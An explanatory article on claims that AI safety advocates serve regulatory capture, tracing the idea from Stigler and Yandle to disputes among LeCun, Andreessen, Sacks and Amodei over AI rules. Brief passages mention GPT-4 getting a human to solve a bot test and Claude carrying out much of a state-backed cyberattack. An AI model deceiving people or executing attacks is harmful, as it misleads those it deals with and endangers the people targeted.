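# The accusation that AI safety advocates serve regulatory capture, and its effect on the debate over AI risk estimates

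## What the accusation says and where its terms come from

Since 2023, critics have accused people who warn of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) of helping a few large AI companies, knowingly or not, to obtain rules that shut out competitors or delay stricter regulation. An exchange in November 2025 shows the accusation in a typical form. On 13 November, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack companies and government agencies "without substantial human intervention". Anthropic believed this was the first documented case on such a scale. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, responded in a social media post, reproduced by Common Dreams, that AI was "going to destroy us" unless the country made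 regulating it a national priority "tomorrow". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, answered him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." According to the technology news site The Stack, LeCun also said that Anthropic was "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that regulation would wipe out open-source models. These models are often called open-weight because their developers publish the trained parameters, which lets anyone run or alter them.

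LeCun's reply claims that the report is weak, that Anthropic published it to get rules that would hurt its rivals, and that Murphy, though sincere, is helping it do so. Security specialists did find the report thin. The Stack collected complaints that it gave defenders no indicators of compromise (the domain names, file fingerprints and similar traces that would help them recognise the attack), so outsiders could verify little of it. However, the security firm Volexity had reported in October, with such details, that a group it linked to China was using language models in its operations, so Anthropic was not the only source for the general claim that such groups use them. This evidence doesn't show why Anthropic published the report. LeCun's claim about its motive relied on the economic idea of regulatory capture.

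### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the process by which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. Economists usually associate the idea with George Stigler, but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that his 1971 article, *The theory of economic regulation*, never uses the phrase. Stigler argued in the article that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, and that the rules then work mainly for its benefit.

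Stigler's explanation starts from the effort it takes to follow policy. In his day, quotas on imported oil cost Americans $5 billion a year or more in higher prices. Spread over some 200 million people, that was about $25 each, too little to make it worth anyone's while to study oil policy and organise against it. The oil industry gained enough from the quotas to justify a long campaign. Voters also choose representatives only every few years, and on all issues at once. A politician cannot keep a seat with the support of people who mildly dislike oil quotas, farm subsidies and airport subsidies, while each industry that loses its quota or subsidy works hard to elect somebody else.

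The number of firms matters too. Every firm gains from a law that favours its industry, whether or not it helped pay for the lobbying, so each is tempted to let the others pay. A handful of firms can overcome this problem more easily than thousands can, and far more easily than millions of consumers. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took this point from the economist Mancur Olson. Stigler offered the link between concentration and lobbying money only as a plausible conjecture.

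Stigler listed four favours an industry can seek from the state. The first is a cash subsidy, but new firms will arrive to share the money, so an industry with political power often prefers something else. The second is control over the entry of new rivals. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The third is action against substitutes, which butter producers sought against margarine, and the fourth is price fixing by the state. The accusation against AI companies mostly concerns entry and substitutes. A compulsory licence to train large models would control entry, and a rule that made it risky to publish a model's parameters would hold back a substitute for paid access to closed models.

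Critics who make the accusation usually say that AI rules would favour giants over start-ups, but Stigler thought that political bargaining gave small firms more influence than they would have in an unregulated market. Under the original oil quotas, for example, the smallest refineries received 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. The argument about start-ups depends instead on the fixed cost of compliance, which takes a smaller share of revenue at firms that earn more. Conversable Economist (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman: the tests that American regulators require for new drugs, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, whose costs led many smaller banks to close or sell. Peltzman allows that such rules may benefit health or safety on balance and still weaken competition. So even clear evidence that an AI rule favours established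 firms would not settle whether the rule is worth having.

Stigler's own evidence was mixed. He examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s and found them looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railroads had less to fear from trucking, as his theory predicted. He also examined when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, but more than half of his coefficients in that analysis were statistically insignificant, and he called the results "not robust". A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Writers have still applied the theory to AI with some confidence. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them, because badly designed restrictions bring them concentrated benefits while the costs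 are spread thinly across everyone else. That is a good reason to ask who gains from a proposed rule, but it doesn't replace examining the rule itself.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler had little to say about people who support a rule on moral grounds, and the debate over AI includes many of them. Bruce Yandle included such people in his account of regulation in 1983, when he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. Yandle recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that he joined a White House council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics and save industry money. He was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly rules, and that some were afraid he would get rid of them.

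His example is the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support it because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because it shuts down their legal competitors one day a week. The Baptists supply a public reason that politicians can repeat in speeches. The bootleggers have no such reason to offer, but as an organised group with profits at stake, they can supply the resources politicians need to win elections. Either group alone might fail, but together they make the law easy for politicians to support. Regulators are also content because the law is easy to administer.

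In Yandle's story, the Baptists get the Sunday bar closures they want, and he wrote plainly that both they and the bootleggers gain. A critic who calls the Baptists dupes has to add a further claim, for example that they do not know who else profits, or that the law defeats their purpose because people drink as much as before and buy from criminals instead. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude", while recording its use on subjects from antitrust to the North American free trade agreement. The libertarian magazine Reason has since applied it to AI regulation under the title "AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism".

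### The useful idiot

The phrase "useful idiot" describes someone missing from Yandle's model, a sincere person who does not see whom he is serving. The earliest example in Word Histories' *‘useful idiot’* (2021) is from an 1864 account of French politics in a London weekly. An angry voter had written to the deputy Émile Ollivier, which gave him the pretext he wanted for explaining himself in public. The weekly called the voter one of the "useful idiots" found in every constituency.

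The phrase "useful idiot" took on its present political sense in the late 1940s. In 1946 the Croatian writer Bogdan Raditsa told American readers that Yugoslav communists used an expression he translated as "useful innocents" for true democrats who agreed to collaborate with them. Raditsa counted himself among the innocents. In April 1948 Mario Scelba, the Italian interior minister, called the Socialist leader Pietro Nenni the "No. 1 useful idiot" assisting the Communists.

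Many people credit the phrase "useful idiots" to Lenin, almost certainly wrongly. Baker (2014), in *USEFUL IDIOTS*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, observed that an Italian newspaper hostile to the Communists was using it in June 1948, and that by 1951 writers were attributing it to the Communists themselves. A book that appears to date from 1951 already names Lenin, who had died in 1924. Searches of his papers have found nothing like it, and the *Yale Book of Quotations* treats the attribution as an apparent myth. Steinbok (2010), in *Quote*, on the same mailing list, relayed the further objection that by 1924 the Bolsheviks had no substantial Western allies outside the party for Lenin to insult.

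In the Cold War, then, the label came mostly from opponents, who claimed to see a manipulation that its victim could not. The label did not imply that the victim's cause was wrong. Raditsa's innocents were mistaken about their allies, but not necessarily about democracy. Similarly, a safety advocate (someone who presses for rules on AI, or a slowdown, because of possible catastrophe) could unknowingly serve a company's interests and still be right about the danger.

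### Four claims that critics run together

Many critics of safety advocates never use the phrase. They speak of people "being played" or giving "ammunition", and under these words they make at least four different claims:

1. AI companies exploit advocates who sincerely fear a catastrophe.
2. Advocates sound the alarm because someone pays them to.
3. Company leaders exaggerate the danger to win rules that protect their firms.
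4. Company leaders exaggerate the danger to advertise their products, or to draw attention away from harms that AI is doing already.

Strictly, only the claim about exploitation is the "useful idiot" charge. LeCun made it well before his reply to Murphy. The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023) reported his worry that doomsday talk from fellow scientists was giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open-source research. The forum page *Regulate Us!* has what appears to be a copy of his post, which tells the campaigners to expect "the exact opposite effect of what you seek", because without open models a small number of companies would control AI.

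An advocate who is paid to raise the alarm profits from the campaign and is not a dupe, unless the salary has shaped what he sincerely believes. A movement can contain both dupes and paid advocates. The investor Marc Andreessen alleged this in a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, where he described sincere campaigners as "used as cover" and professional safety researchers as "paid to be doomers".

The claim that executives exaggerate to win protective rules does not depend on advocates playing any part. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* reports that LeCun made this claim about Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, which covers the Murphy exchange, notes that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser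 on AI, has accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

Companies could also exaggerate AI risk to advertise their products or to distract from present harms, and neither motive depends on new rules. The day after Anthropic published its report on the cyberattack, Jones (2025) wrote in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing* that in AI marketing "the more apocalyptic the better", since a model dangerous enough for state hackers must be a good model. Jones also cited contrary research suggesting that scandals put customers off and that vague or repeated disclosures can provoke a backlash. LeCun argued in 2023 that talk of superintelligence wiping out humanity was drawing attention from the exploitation of workers and the theft of data. He made this complaint alongside the one about capture, but the same lobbying record could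 support one and count against the other. A company that exaggerates risk to win protective rules would be expected to lobby for those rules, while one that wants to distract legislators from present harms may prefer that they pass nothing binding.

### How the charge reaches the numbers

People in this debate often express their fear as a number, informally called "p(doom)", which is their probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The term has no standard definition. Some speakers mean extinction only, some set a time limit, and some give the probability on the assumption that AI far beyond human ability already exists. These choices can change the number a good deal without any change of opinion. For example, someone who sees an even chance that such AI arrives this century, and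 a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if it does, can report a p(doom) of 20 percent by assuming the AI exists, or 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 percent for the century without that assumption (leaving aside catastrophes from weaker systems). LeCun is at the low end of the range. According to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he professed "zero concerns" about human extinction in October 2026.

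Accusations about motive would matter less if anyone could check these figures. An insurer may want high premiums, but a customer with the accident records can recount the accidents. No such records exist for extinction by AI. An estimate of that risk depends on how its author weighs arguments about systems more capable than any that exist today, and people dispute how reliable such judgement is. Anyone who cannot weigh the arguments themselves has to decide how far to trust the author.

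The four claims affect that trust in different ways. If an executive talks up the danger to win a law, the estimate may not be what the executive believes, so listeners learn little from it. If a salary has biased a researcher's beliefs, the estimate is sincere but skewed. The "useful idiot" charge proper is about who profits from sincere advocacy. It affects trust in the estimate only if the advocate's belief came from the company that profits, as Murphy's alarm that week came at least partly from Anthropic's report. The charge is therefore no reason to distrust the estimate of someone who reached the same view from published arguments before Anthropic existed.

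LeCun has made both kinds of charge against Amodei. In 2023 he accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, and in 2026, by Forlini's account, he called him "deluded". Both could be true. But if Amodei is deluded, he believes his own warnings, and anyone who wants to know whether he is deluded has to examine his reasons for them, whatever his company stands to gain.

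## The case made by investors and open-model developers

The strongest accusations of regulatory capture come mostly from people who fund AI start-ups or build open-weight models. Strict rules could cost them a great deal, so they have good reason to read proposals closely and some reason to exaggerate the harm. They argue that sincere alarm creates pressure for a law, the companies with the most lawyers and lobbyists settle its details, and the public ends up with fewer suppliers of AI and little extra safety. This argument can hold even if safety advocates are honest and right about the danger.

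### Andreessen's essay

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that backs AI start-ups, made this argument at length in June 2023. He told an interviewer that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels, and that demands for regulation had gone so far that he felt he had to step in (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

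Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, calls the fear of AI a moral panic, though he allows that a panic can start from a legitimate concern. He sorts the people calling for rules into Yandle's two groups, Baptists and bootleggers, using Prohibition as his example. He says the Baptists believe that AI threatens humanity: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it." The bootleggers, in his account, are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source competitors.

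In Andreessen's version, unlike Yandle's, the Baptists lose, because they are "naive ideologues" facing "cynical operators", and they are left wondering how their reform went wrong. He gives one precedent, the Dodd-Frank Act, and concludes that bootleggers use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right". Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is more likely than not could accept the argument up to this point, and it would give them a reason to watch who drafts the law.

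In a podcast the next month, Andreessen said that big companies want a system in which anyone in the AI business needs "fleets of lawyers" and has to work through compliance checklists (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*). He thought their lobbyists were targeting open-source projects as well as start-ups. A spokesperson for a16z declined to say which companies he meant.

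Andreessen is less careful about safety researchers. He defines bootleggers as people who profit when rules shield them from competitors, but then says that anyone who draws a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" is probably one. A university researcher earns nothing from a licence that keeps start-ups out of the market. They may still have a financial reason to sound alarmed, but that is a different accusation and needs its own evidence. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, reported that one of the links offered as evidence led to researchers who already worked at Stanford and had found many benefits in AI along with some causes for concern.

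Andreessen also says that it is not enough to "impugn their motives", and that readers should consider both groups' arguments on their merits. He argues that the fear of extinction rests on a category error, because AI is mathematics and code that did not evolve to fight for survival, and so it has no goals and will not come to want anyone dead. He adds that the people who fear it offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say what would prove them wrong. He then returns to motives, which he says he would not normally do. He suggests that some AI builders confess guilt to boast of their importance, that safety professionals are "paid to be doomers", and that the movement resembles an apocalyptic cult.

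These suggestions explain why people might hold a mistaken belief, so they assume he has already shown that the belief is mistaken. His first argument doesn't show that. A chess program is not alive and did not evolve, yet it reliably works towards checkmate, and safety advocates worry about systems that pursue objectives in roughly this sense. The complaint about testability is more serious because it applies to anyone's estimate of the risk.

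Andreessen is open about his own interest. He ends the a16z essay by saying that he and his firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI builders as they can. He also sat on the board of Meta, which was about to release its Llama 2 model openly. Rules that burdened start-ups or open models could therefore have cost him money.

### The Dodd-Frank precedent

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis. Andreessen says reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks took over the effort and are now "much, much larger". This is a precedent for regulatory capture only if the law helped the banks grow and the banks wanted it, or at least shaped it to their advantage.

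The largest banks did grow, but part of that growth came before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. In 2008 alone, JPMorgan Chase took over Bear Stearns and most of Washington Mutual, and Wells Fargo bought Wachovia. A comparison that starts in 2008 counts these emergency mergers as effects of the law. Andreessen has better support in Sam Peltzman's point that compliance costs led many smaller banks to close or sell. But the number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s, and Dodd-Frank also required regulators to hold the largest banks to stricter standards than small ones. The law probably increased concentration somewhat, but the size of the banks today doesn't show how much.

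The big banks lobbied hard, mostly to weaken the law rather than to promote it as a barrier against small rivals, and they fought its limits on derivatives and on trading with their own money. In the podcast, Andreessen argued that lawyers and lobbyists had largely written the law, and that it left the biggest banks about where they were. Confino notes that many experts share the broad view that the law was ineffectual, while the failures of regional banks in 2023 exposed weaknesses outside the biggest banks.

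If that account is right, the banks resemble an industry that could not stop a law and settled for a mild one, whereas bootleggers in Yandle's sense want the law to pass. The difference affects what a safety advocate should do, because the remedy for a law that lobbyists have weakened could be a stricter law, and Andreessen uses the example to argue against having one. Dodd-Frank shows that reformers can win a statute and still miss their aim, but it is poor evidence that big companies used the reformers to get a statute the companies wanted.

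### Licences and open models in late 2023

The charge spread in the autumn of 2023, around the time President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, gave the mildest version, which did not question the advocates' honesty. "There's a possibility that AI doomers could be unintentionally aiding big tech firms," he said in TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*. He reasoned that heavy regulation based on fear would suit those who want rules only the biggest companies can afford to follow. Y Combinator takes shares in the start-ups it supports, so Tan too had an interest in keeping their costs down.

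TheWrap's columnist went a little further. Executives from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the columnist thought they could hardly be upset if this also weakened their competition. The columnist also cited new research indicating that language models could do little beyond their training, which made the talk of doom seem overblown. That claim about the models' limits has held up poorly. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models have discovered a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, although experts said the attack needs impractical amounts of computing power.

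Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, accused the companies of spreading fear of AI on purpose. He called compulsory licences for AI work a "massively, colossally dumb idea", and he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Ng runs AI Fund, which builds and finances AI start-ups. "Creating" is too strong, because Eliezer Yudkowsky and others were warning of extinction years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The companies could have amplified the fear, as TheWrap's columnist put it, but to show that they did so to hold back open source, Ng would have needed evidence of what they wanted from legislators.

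LeCun accompanied his accusation against Altman, Hassabis and Amodei with an argument for open models, which Tangermann describes in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*. LeCun expects AI systems to become the store of all human knowledge and culture. If so, he argued, the platforms have to be open, because only then can everyone contribute to them, and control by a few companies would be a greater danger than a runaway machine. He also argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can give AI systems objectives and guardrails that keep them controllable.

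The argument about concentrated control is stronger than the complaint about compliance costs because it weighs one large risk against another. A safety advocate who accepts that concentrated control is dangerous has to explain why an uncontrolled release would be worse. Its weakness is that anyone can alter an open model, so the guardrails LeCun had in mind last only as long as each user chooses to keep them.

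LeCun was a senior executive at Meta, which stood to gain if open models flourished. His own account in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* suggests that he did not simply adopt his employer's view. He says Meta's leaders debated every week whether to release Llama 2 openly, and that he and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, argued vehemently for it until Mark Zuckerberg agreed.

### The attacks on Anthropic, 2025 and 2026

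David Sacks made the charge against Anthropic in October 2025, while he was the White House adviser on AI. Before entering government, he had co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in technology start-ups. He was responding to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had just published. Clark wrote that he was optimistic about technology but also deeply afraid, and he compared advanced AI to a mysterious creature that people would be foolish to mistake for a predictable machine. Sacks made the accusation of fear-mongering that The Decoder quotes, and he blamed Anthropic for a rush of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

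Amodei responded for Anthropic a few days later, pointing out that the California transparency law it had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He also said that Anthropic sold its models to many start-ups and had no reason to harm its own customers. The exemption directly addresses the claim about small firms. The argument about customers is narrower because it applies to start-ups that bring Anthropic revenue by building on Claude, but not to those that train rival models and may take revenue away. Neither point addresses open-weight models from companies too large for the exemption.

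At the 2026 VivaTech technology fair in Paris, LeCun said that companies like Anthropic are "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". He compared them to the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire, which tried to resist the printing press, and said that anyone who blocks language models because they seem dangerous is "a medieval obscurantist". In his view, the models spread knowledge but do not generate it, and society will cope with their misuse as it coped with spam and email scams.

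The comparison with printing works only if a language model is like a book. A person still has to carry out the burglary that a printed manual describes, but Anthropic's report of November 2025 described Claude carrying out much of a cyberattack itself. LeCun could reply, as he did at the time, that the report was thin, but then the dispute is about what the models can do, which the history of printing can't settle.

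LeCun had left Meta by the time of this speech, so his old salary no longer explains his view. But he had new professional interests. He had founded AMI Labs, which is trying to surpass language models with a different kind of system, and was promoting Project Tapestry, a plan for institutions to jointly train an open foundation model. French Tech Journal adds that Meta has since "clammed up" and that Chinese laboratories now lead in open models.

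### A slowdown or a cartel

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the leading AI companies to slow down together under outside evaluation. VandeHei and Allen report that Altman agreed within hours, and that Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction. Critics who had talked about barriers to entry now had a second objection, that competitors who agree to produce less appear to be a cartel.

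Sacks had left his White House post in March but still helped lead the president's council of science advisers. Constantin (2026) summarises his reply in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Sacks said that Anthropic and OpenAI should go ahead if they wanted to slow down, since the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He said they should stop pretending that antitrust law must be suspended "so you can form a cartel", and stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability. He also doubted the independence of METR, the evaluation group that Amodei had named as a suitable inspector.

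The commentator Erick Erickson expanded on this in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He disclosed no stake in an AI company. He found the best evidence in Amodei's essay, where Amodei wrote that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled the companies' discussions. Erickson took this to mean that Amodei knew the talks would otherwise violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. Erickson added that Amodei asked for audits and transparency but did not mention liability. A large company can easily absorb the cost of an audit, while the cost of liability grows with the harm a product does.

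Erickson thought the antitrust problem was real, while Sacks treated it as a pretence, even though he told the companies to *agree* not to build superintelligence. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had already warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause of the kind Anthropic had raised. Each company can lawfully slow down by itself, but it then risks being overtaken by the others, which is why they would want an agreement. So Amodei's request has an innocent explanation. But companies planning a cartel would need the same legal protection, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" while proposing another way to structure safety talks.

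Erickson puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones, so rivals would soon catch up with a cartel of leading companies that paused on its own. The pause would benefit the cartel only if the law bound everyone. Amodei called for a binding law in his second essay, in November, arguing that nothing else could ensure universal compliance. A would-be monopolist would want such a law, but so would someone who sincerely feared that the least careful company would overtake the rest.

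Liability has limits as an alternative. Constantin notes that the European Union has already chosen it, and that from 9 December 2026 its rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person need not prove negligence. That may work well for ordinary harms, but liability gives the weakest incentive to prevent extinction, the outcome safety advocates fear most, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth and nobody would be left to sue.

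Erickson also alleged a coordinated campaign. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic on 8 September with a post warning that the industry was "gambling with our lives". The post drew 165 million views. According to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation. Erickson pointed to funding links with two early Anthropic investors. The first three accounts to spread the post belonged to people whose groups received money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs Jaan Tallinn's giving. Coxon had once held a scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who by Erickson's count has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy.

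These links show that some of Anthropic's investors also fund the movement that wants to regulate it. A plot to protect the investment would produce that pattern, but so would two rich men fearing AI, giving money to people who share the fear, and investing in the company that seemed most worried about safety. The column also needs checking because Erickson says at the end that he asked Claude to pull the threads together and that it wrote nearly all of the text. Claude's conclusion that the affair looked like a campaign for capture therefore adds no independent evidence to Erickson's. The column says Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, but Tallinn did. It dates Sacks's reply to a Friday, although Amodei's essay came out on a Saturday, and it names Meta's open models as the competitor most at risk, when Meta had already pulled back from open release.

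Other conservative writers made the charge that autumn with less detail. Carney (2026), in *Big AI teams up with Big Government*, warned that the two were "getting in bed together". Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued from the company's finances that unless its revenue keeps accelerating, Anthropic cannot afford to lose an "effective oligopoly". *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, makes the case more carefully and sets Amodei's motives aside. It compares AI safety rules to a generic-drug approval process that was designed by the makers of the original drugs and is so costly that no generic ever reaches the market. The comparison is useful because it focuses on the process. Generic drugs do need some quality check, and its fairness depends on who designs it and what it costs. Anyone can examine both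 without knowing what Amodei privately wants.

Sacks answered the November essay in similar terms, calling the plan "regulatory capture". He wrote that big laboratories can absorb its fixed costs, especially when they sell a single family of models, but that the same costs would not work "at all for the long tail of small custom models" that businesses are now building. His objection has force if the duties apply to those small models, but very little if they apply only to the handful of companies training the most capable systems. Safety advocates face an awkward choice because, as VandeHei and Allen point out, they have long warned about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. They could exempt such models, which would answer Sacks's complaint but leave that danger unaddressed, or cover them and impose costs on the developers he says he is defending.

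## The case made by critics of large technology companies

Digital-rights groups, AI ethics researchers and writers on the left also accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, but they fear it will lead to weak regulation. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued in October 2026 that the companies should face liability under existing laws and were instead making "a ploy for regulatory capture", according to *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026). David Sacks used nearly the same words that autumn, and he too preferred liability to a new approval process. But Sacks wanted to spare small developers new rules, whereas many critics of Big Tech want more rules. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), for example, blames Congress for never having regulated the markets on which AI depends, such as cloud computing, search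 and app stores, and calls on it to create a new expert agency.

Besides distraction and advertising, these critics object that talk of extinction makes the companies look like the only people able to control their products.

### Distraction and advertising

Critics point to present harms such as biased decisions about jobs and credit, disinformation, surveillance and badly paid data work. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) writes that the choice between apocalypse and redemption "asks us to ignore data centers and AI war machines" while executives get rich. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings were like someone calling "look over here", in remarks reproduced in *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (University of Washington Tech Policy Lab, 2026). In *Sam Altman's Personal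 Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, Aronoff (2026) adds that chief executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of regulating their companies. Her point also applies to people who accuse Dario Amodei of bad faith, since they too keep the conversation on his character.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has described how this distraction could shape legislation. In the institute's *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI*, she says that OpenAI's calls for regulation always carry a qualifier, such as a capability threshold, that excludes "everything that they already have out in commercial use". A law with such a qualifier would look strict without changing anything for products already on sale. That would depend on where legislators set the threshold. The European Union's AI Act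 places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold low enough to cover models that companies already sell.

If "AI safety" refers only to future catastrophes, legislators may not consult experts on discrimination when they seek advice on it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, also warns that this narrow definition would let developers talk about safety while resisting effective rules.

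Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) applies the advertising argument to a famous story about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In the model's "system card", a published account of its testing and risks, OpenAI described how GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a test designed to keep out bots, but left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the experiment. The article notes that companies publish such cards voluntarily, and suggests that they make their products sound scarier than they are because this is "the best advertising money can't buy".

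The omission is a good reason to distrust the story, but it is weaker evidence of a sales strategy. Customers want a model that is both powerful and obedient, and a story about deception makes it look only powerful. The cards are also no longer purely voluntary. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to publish reports on the risks of new models.

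### The tobacco comparison and the EU AI Act

AlgorithmWatch, a European digital-rights group, published the most ambitious version of the distraction argument in April 2026. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written by the group's head of journalism, begins with a meeting of American cigarette executives at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. Faced with evidence that smoking was harmful, they decided to ask for more evidence instead of attacking the findings directly. Other industries copied their mantra, "More research is needed". Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something "radically new" when they draw attention to a possible future harm so large that present harms look small beside it, and imply that only the makers of these systems can harness them. He adds that even the nuclear industry always played down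 the risk of catastrophe.

The AI industry has warned of extinction while also calling for more research, as tobacco companies did, so the contrast with tobacco is too sharp. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Amodei responded that the immaturity of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", as Yew and Judge (2025) report in *Anti-Regulatory AI*. They also cite work by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who liken demands for "evidence-based" AI policy to the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. Other executives dismiss the future risks altogether. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, quote one at a large technology company who opposed regulation "until we see some meaningful harm that is actually happening".

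Kayser-Bril also claims that extinction talk helped weaken the AI Act. European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In March 2023, during negotiations over the Act, Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, and in May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement on extinction. In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the statement's words in a speech and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. By his account, she pushed to water down much of the Act a few months afterwards. He thinks executives probably saw that the story worked and kept telling it, and that a secret plan is unlikely.

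The order of these events doesn't show that one caused another, and the text of the Act fits his explanation poorly. The Commission's 2021 draft had no separate duties for general-purpose models. The final Act of 2024 added them, with the strictest for the most capable models, and kept rules on uses such as hiring and credit scoring. If fear of catastrophe affected the law, it most likely did so by adding the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission did propose delaying the rules on high-risk uses, but not until November 2025, more than two years after the speech.

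Some of the weakening also began too early for extinction talk to explain it. In 2021, Google asked for the Act to exempt open-source software, which it called vital to innovation, and the final text includes a limited exemption. Altman applied more direct pressure in May 2023 by warning that OpenAI would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. Brookings' *The Three Challenges of AI Regulation* recounts that Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, called this blackmail.

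Other critics explain the retreat from regulation differently. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* blames an aggressive campaign to portray rules as needless bureaucracy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) blames governments' fear of losing a technological race to a rival power. Neither explanation depends on anyone believing that AI could cause human extinction. To show that warnings of extinction caused the retreat, Kayser-Bril would need evidence from the negotiations, such as an official who gave up a rule on discrimination because catastrophe seemed more urgent.

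Kayser-Bril's other examples are also weak. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the call for a moratorium, so Musk's failure to follow it is little evidence of their strategy. Kayser-Bril also alleges that Musk promoted the hyperloop, an imaginary transport system, in 2013 to stop California from building a high-speed railway, but the state began building it in 2015.

### Safety research and voluntary standards

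Yew and Judge describe a subtler process, in which safety research steers governments away from binding law. They start from a 2003 article by the legal scholar Tim Wu on file-sharing networks that avoided copyright law. Wu distinguished avoiding existing laws from changing future ones, which he associated mainly with lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that technology can do both. For example, a company that trains a model on synthetic data can argue that privacy law does not apply because it generated the data and never "collected" it from anyone. Technology can also change future laws, because safety tests can influence what governments enact.

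The critics' main example is the evaluation, a test of what a model can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework of "if-then" commitments, under which the company will adopt certain safeguards if an evaluation shows that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. The companies describe their evaluations as rigorous, which makes the commitments credible, but they also describe the science of evaluation as "nascent", which gives governments a reason to fund more research before passing laws. That research then makes the evaluations look more rigorous and the voluntary commitments look more adequate.

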